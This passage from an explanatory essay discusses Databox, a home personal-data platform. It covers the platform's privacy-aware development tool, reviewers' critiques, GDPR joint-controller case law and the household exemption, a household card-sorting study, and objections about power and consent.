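The developer cannot change the first answer to "no" without deleting the profiler, because building a health profile is a form of evaluation. The heart trace also meets the fifth criterion, so the app would normally need an impact assessment whatever the developer answers to the other seven questions.

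Criteria 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 depend on facts outside the app. Its diagram doesn't show how many customers the insurer has or what the insurer will do with the score. The form therefore includes a question about any further processing after export. Developers who work for an insurer may have to ask their client for these facts, and they need some training to judge, for example, who counts as vulnerable.

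An app's design is more informative about the fourth criterion, because the development environment can check what data the app collects and how often. Lodge and Crabtree contrast a camera that streams continuously, which clearly makes systematic monitoring possible, with one that takes a picture every hour, which may not. But hourly pictures of a living room could still reveal a household's routine, so the developer must consider what the camera can see as well as how often it records.

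The environment publishes the developer's answers with the app, even if no assessment follows. Lodge and Crabtree regard this as evidence of due diligence. Users and regulators can question the specific answers, but publishing them does not prove that they are correct. If an assessment is necessary, the controller still has to carry it out.

### What developers and companies thought of the tool

The team presented the environment at events over two years. Lodge and colleagues estimate that about 200 developers encountered it at hackathons. About 1,000 people saw it or the wider Databox system at outreach events, mainly the Mozilla Festival. About 2,000 more saw it at a five-day innovation showcase run by BT, a telecoms company and project partner.

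Developers generally found it easy to understand how to link nodes. Novices struggled with the idea that a node runs only when data reach it, and when asked what they found hardest, they most often answered "JavaScript". This is a problem for a tool meant partly for hobbyists, because custom logic still depended heavily on the function node. Some people did not know what to make with the tool, which one developer called "half the trouble". Experienced developers wanted a clearer overview of the data passing between nodes.

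At the Mozilla Festival, visitors were more interested in consent and risk than in programming. Many at the BT showcase saw the tool as a way to make data processing transparent before the GDPR took effect, and they readily suggested uses in insurance, banking, advertising, medical trials and managed housing. In response to feedback, the team added data formats after its first festival hackathon, improved the risk display after its second festival and further developed the tracking of personal data after the BT showcase.

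Lodge and colleagues chose not to run usability tests. They follow Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton, who argue that testing a new kind of system too early can lead designers to perfect the details of the wrong idea. On this view, an early system is a sketch, and its designers should first find out whether it could be useful. Lodge and colleagues concede that a usability engineer might see their evidence as "a handful of anecdotes".

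Their argument is a reasonable case against measuring how quickly people find a button, but a less convincing one against testing whether the tool improves privacy. A small experiment could have examined that, even with a rough prototype. The attendance figures count people who encountered the tool, many of them briefly, and do not show whether any developer collected less data because of a label or a rating. They also provide little evidence about the later features, because the team extended the personal data tracking in response to the BT showcase and published the impact assessment form in 2019.

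The first reviewer of Lodge and Crabtree's 2019 paper raised the same objection in a report that the journal *Sensors* published. The reviewer found it plausible that the tool would make designers more aware of privacy and their apps more private, but noted that the paper evaluated neither claim. The reviewer asked for feedback from developers who had used the tool and a comparison of apps built with and without it. The reviewer was satisfied with the revision and recommended publication, although the published paper contains no user study. Lodge and Crabtree left one to future work, as Lodge and colleagues had done a year earlier. They wanted to wait until Databox supported enough data sources for developers to face real privacy trade-offs.

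The first reviewer also asked how the tool improved on existing methods, since it too seemed to require an analysis of data flows. With LINDDUN, one such method, developers draw a diagram of the data flows and look for privacy threats in it, so mistakes in the diagram carry over into the results. In the Databox environment the diagram is the program, so developers do not have to keep a separate one accurate. This advantage is smaller for apps that rely on function nodes, because the diagram does not show what the code in those nodes does.

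The second reviewer warned that machine-learning algorithms were getting better results from less data, which could make the tool's advice about impact assessments wrong. If a new algorithm could infer gender from two axes of movement, for example, the accelerometer rule would be out of date and the tool would omit a label the developer needed. Somebody would have to revise the rules as research advanced. The reviewer also wanted the community to be able to test the tool. Lodge and Crabtree's paper links to the code and an online version, and the University of Nottingham's Mixed Reality Laboratory was still advertising a trial version in June 2020.

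## How lawyers, computer scientists and households responded

Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree's proposal depends on knowing who the controller is, because the controller must demonstrate compliance. A company that receives data from a Databox app is an obvious candidate. But the household runs the box, and the platform's developers decide how it works. In *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* (2020), Chen, Edwards and colleagues warn that the household and the developers might share a controller's duties, which could discourage people from building or using privacy tools like Databox. Urquhart, who co-wrote the accountability proposal, was also one of this paper's four authors.

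### How a household or a developer could become a controller

Under the GDPR, two or more parties are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to process personal data. They must agree on who meets which duties. The data subject can still exercise rights against any of them, and each can be liable for all of the damage.

The EU Court of Justice applies this definition broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that an organisation with a Facebook fan page shared control with Facebook over data about the page's visitors. By creating the page, the organisation let Facebook place cookies on visitors' devices, and it chose the criteria for the visitor statistics. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which caused visitors' browsers to send data to Facebook. Although the retailer could not see these data, the Court held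 it jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting them, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that setting up technology in a certain way can be enough to make somebody a joint controller.

Suppose a homeowner installs a Databox app that lists the phones on the home network and reports unfamiliar ones to a security company. When a friend visits, the app adds the friend's phone to the list. The homeowner chose the app and switched it on, much as the retailer chose to embed the button, so the homeowner may be jointly responsible with the security company. The friend could then ask the homeowner for a copy of the data.

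The platform's developers may share control because they determine which data the components can exchange. The Court has held repeatedly that a controller need not have access to the data. In *IAB Europe* (2024), it held that an advertising trade body without direct access to the data could be a joint controller because it set binding technical rules for recording users' consent. Databox's designers also set rules for recording consent, although they publish software and do not run a membership scheme. Even if the developers are controllers, they cannot supply a copy of the friend's data or delete it if they cannot see it.

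Chen and colleagues report no evidence that these risks have deterred anyone. The owner of an ordinary cloud-connected camera also helps a company collect data about guests, and resembles the retailer in *Fashion ID* more closely than a Databox owner does. The law therefore gives the camera owner no obvious reason to avoid Databox in particular. The concern is more serious for volunteers who contribute code to an open-source project and have no revenue or lawyers.

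### Whether the household exemption applies

The GDPR does not cover an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. If this exemption protects the homeowner, the friend has no GDPR claim against them. Chen and colleagues find three reasons for the exemption in older Swedish, European and international documents: imposing a controller's duties on private individuals would be unfair, the risk to others is small, and enforcement would itself be intrusive. Without the exemption, people might have to open their diaries to anyone mentioned in them.

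The Court has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption did not cover a camera a man had installed to protect his family and home, because the camera also recorded a public space. Chen and colleagues infer that a household loses the exemption if its system collects personal data from outside the family or sends personal data outside the home. The app that reports the friend's phone does both.

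Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues at the University of Cambridge disagree in *Decentralized data processing* (2020). They studied several personal data stores, including Databox. On their reading, the man in *Ryneš* lost the exemption because his camera pointed outwards, and would have kept it if the camera had filmed only his own property, even when visitors appeared. They add that using an online service cannot by itself end the exemption, because the GDPR's recitals, unlike the previous directive, mention personal social networking and online activity. They think the exemption might end if an app paid users to collect data about other people.

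They also point out that nobody else could have been the controller in *Ryneš*, so exempting the man would have left passers-by unprotected. With a personal data store, the platform or the app developer usually remains responsible, so the Court has less reason to be strict with the household.

This reading fits *Ryneš* better, because the Court's reasoning concerned public space, not guests. It works less well for the apps that Databox most encourages. If the phone-listing app keeps all its data at home, the security company receives nothing and may deny that it is a controller. Since the homeowner is exempt, the friend may then struggle to find anyone who must answer a request.

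### Dividing the responsibility

In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the Court held that joint controllers do not have to bear equal responsibility, and that each party's share depends on the stage and degree of its involvement. Chen and colleagues see this as a partial remedy and propose also looking at the kind of control each party has. System developers decide how components exchange data, so they should prevent unauthorised sharing. Manufacturers decide what data devices collect, so they should not collect too much. App developers decide how to turn data into decisions. Homeowners decide which functions to switch on, and should not use them to monitor the neighbours.

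The existing law supports this division only in part. Joint controllers are supposed to make an arrangement, but a homeowner who downloads an open-source app may never have met the people who wrote it. Assessing how involved each party was helps a court divide compensation after something has gone wrong, but it is less useful for deciding in advance who should inform the friend or carry out an impact assessment. Whatever the parties arrange, the friend can still exercise rights against any of them. National laws could restrict those rights to protect homeowners, but the rules might then differ between countries.

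Janssen and colleagues approach the platform's role by comparing three imaginary personal data stores:

| Platform | Source of income | Control over apps | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | App listings, data transfers, and a share of download and in-app sales | Its own tools and app store are compulsory | Joint controller with the app developer |
| Physical box | App listings and a share of download sales | It provides tools and a store, but users can install apps from elsewhere | Joint controller with the app developer |
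| Open-source software | None directly from data processing | No store and no compulsory tools | Probably not a controller |

The first two platforms profit when apps process more data, so they have purposes of their own. Databox, a research project with free code, resembled the third. A company that sold the boxes and charged developers for a place in the app store would resemble the second, even if it used the same software. The platform's legal role therefore depends partly on who makes money from it, not only on its architecture.

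Janssen and colleagues also note that the Databox papers do not identify the controller of data that are only stored on the box. This gap is important in a proposal about accountability because it leaves unclear who must demonstrate that the stored data are secure. Another platform, Dataswift, names its users as controllers of their own data. Janssen and colleagues reject this solution because it would make people responsible for protecting themselves while companies made many of the important decisions.

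### What households made of the idea

The legal debate mostly concerns a homeowner and outsiders, but much household data describes several people who live together. Researchers at the University of Nottingham ran the "cardboard box" study from September to December 2018 to examine how household members think about sharing this data. They used a mock-up because Databox was not ready for deployment. They recruited 22 households around the UK through their own social networks, and 38 people took part.

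The mock-up had a red box labelled "Keep My Data Private" and a blue one labelled "Others Can Access My Data". Participants sorted two decks of 24 cards into the boxes. Each card in the first deck described a type of data, such as browsing history or smart bathroom readings, and participants decided whether to share it with somebody they knew. The second deck described outside apps that would process those data. The researchers cared more about people's reasons than about where they put the cards, so they recorded the discussions, which lasted between 50 minutes and two hours.

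Three-quarters of the participants could see a place for Databox in their everyday lives. Those who could not were mostly worried about keeping all their data in one place. Some saw the box as a potential "honey pot" for thieves, the same comparison Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree had made for central servers.

Most participants would let people they knew see most types of data. Many already did, through a shared tablet or a joint account. They were much more protective of messages, financial records, biometric data and smart bathroom readings, often because they wanted to avoid having to explain themselves. For instance, someone might be happy for a partner to see that they had spent £100, but not that it all went on sweets. One child refused to let their parents hear conversations with Siri. But a participant who had once left the gas on thought the rest of the household should be able to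 find out.

These answers complicate the case for Databox, because household members can use the same log to question a company and each other. Participants wanted to choose who could see what, when and for what purpose as each situation arose. The researchers doubted that families would write access rules in advance or accept a vote organised by software. Databox relies heavily on such rules, since users set an app's permissions when they install it. Requiring everyone to agree before anyone deletes shared data is also a fixed rule, and it may suit a couple better than parents with a growing teenager.

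A mock-up is an easy way to learn how people reason about an unfamiliar idea, but it cannot show whether they would read a manifest, notice a suspicious export or still open the dashboard after a month. The favourable response came from people in the researchers' own social networks, who were speaking to a team developing the platform. Some participants misunderstood the first deck and talked about companies instead of people they knew. Families also answered together, so a teenager may have kept quiet in front of a parent.

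### Objections about power and consent

Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020), in *Personal information management systems*, doubt that personal data stores would much change the relationship between households and companies. They argue that processing data in people's homes does not shift power to them. Suppose 10,000 households run the damp app. Each household sees its own rating, while the ventilation company sees all 10,000 and can work out which customers are likely to pay for repairs. Many platforms encourage companies to run this kind of analysis across their users. Some also advertise that people who feel in control will be less reluctant to share data.

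Better consent forms do not correct this imbalance. A manifest can show users which data an app requests, but proposals for these systems put less emphasis on explaining why the app needs those data instead of less sensitive ones. Users need legal and technical knowledge to judge the consequences, and they can no longer track the data once a company has them. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh conclude that personal data stores make individuals responsible for managing a problem that companies' business models create.

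They also question who would supervise the apps. A platform operator without access to its users' boxes will struggle to detect a developer who breaks the rules, but giving it access would create a back door into every user's home. An operator that earns its income from developers may also be reluctant to expel them.

This is a strong argument against promising that Databox will "empower" people, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that the box can help companies demonstrate compliance. A company with 10,000 damp ratings still knows less about each home than one with every humidity reading, and Janssen, Cobbe and Singh do not assess how much this difference matters. They reject the suggestion that local controls "negate" data subjects' rights, but accept that a box's records could help people check a company's answer to a request.

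The two Cambridge papers differ slightly on consent. Janssen and colleagues object that personal data stores have no clear way to handle processing that the law permits without the user's agreement, such as processing for taxation or during a pandemic. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh note that the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally still requires consent when an app processes data on the user's own physical device. The objection therefore applies more to stores in the cloud than to a box in the home.

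Janssen and colleagues also warn developers that the GDPR does not distinguish raw readings from calculated results, as engineers may, so a damp rating linked to a customer's address is still personal data. They doubt that software can reliably recognise sensitive data, because sensitivity depends on context. They suggest that a prudent developer should treat all the data on the box as potentially sensitive. The labels in the Databox development environment would then be a prompt for further thought, not a safe basis for relaxing protection.

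Public bodies have been more positive about the general idea. Chen and colleagues cite support for local data storage and analysis from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and from a 2019 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The European Commission also saw significant potential in such tools in its 2020 data strategy. This support is for a class of systems and does not establish that Databox complies with the GDPR.

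### Later use of the article and of Databox

Among these critics, Janssen and colleagues make the most use of the 2019 article. They draw on it to reconstruct how Databox would work, because the platform had no terms of service or privacy policy to examine. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh cite it briefly on accountability, users' control over their data and the need for users' active agreement. Chen and colleagues, including Urquhart, also cite it briefly, on the cloud's dominance and on how Databox supports accountability. None of the three papers tests whether the seven requirements help a company to comply.

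In 2020, Janssen and colleagues described Databox as still under development and not readily available to consumers, although people could already use rivals such as Mydex and Dataswift. The BBC had used Databox software in BBC Box, a 2019 prototype, and BT had been a project partner, but neither is known to have brought a Databox product to market.

Some household products process data locally with no apparent influence from the article. Home Assistant, open-source software that dates from 2013, runs on a small computer in the home and can control many devices without the cloud. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video analyses camera footage on a hub in the home before storing it, encrypted, on Apple's servers. Amazon moved in the opposite direction in March 2025, when it withdrew an option that let some Echo devices in the United States convert speech to text themselves and began sending those users'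 voice recordings to its cloud.
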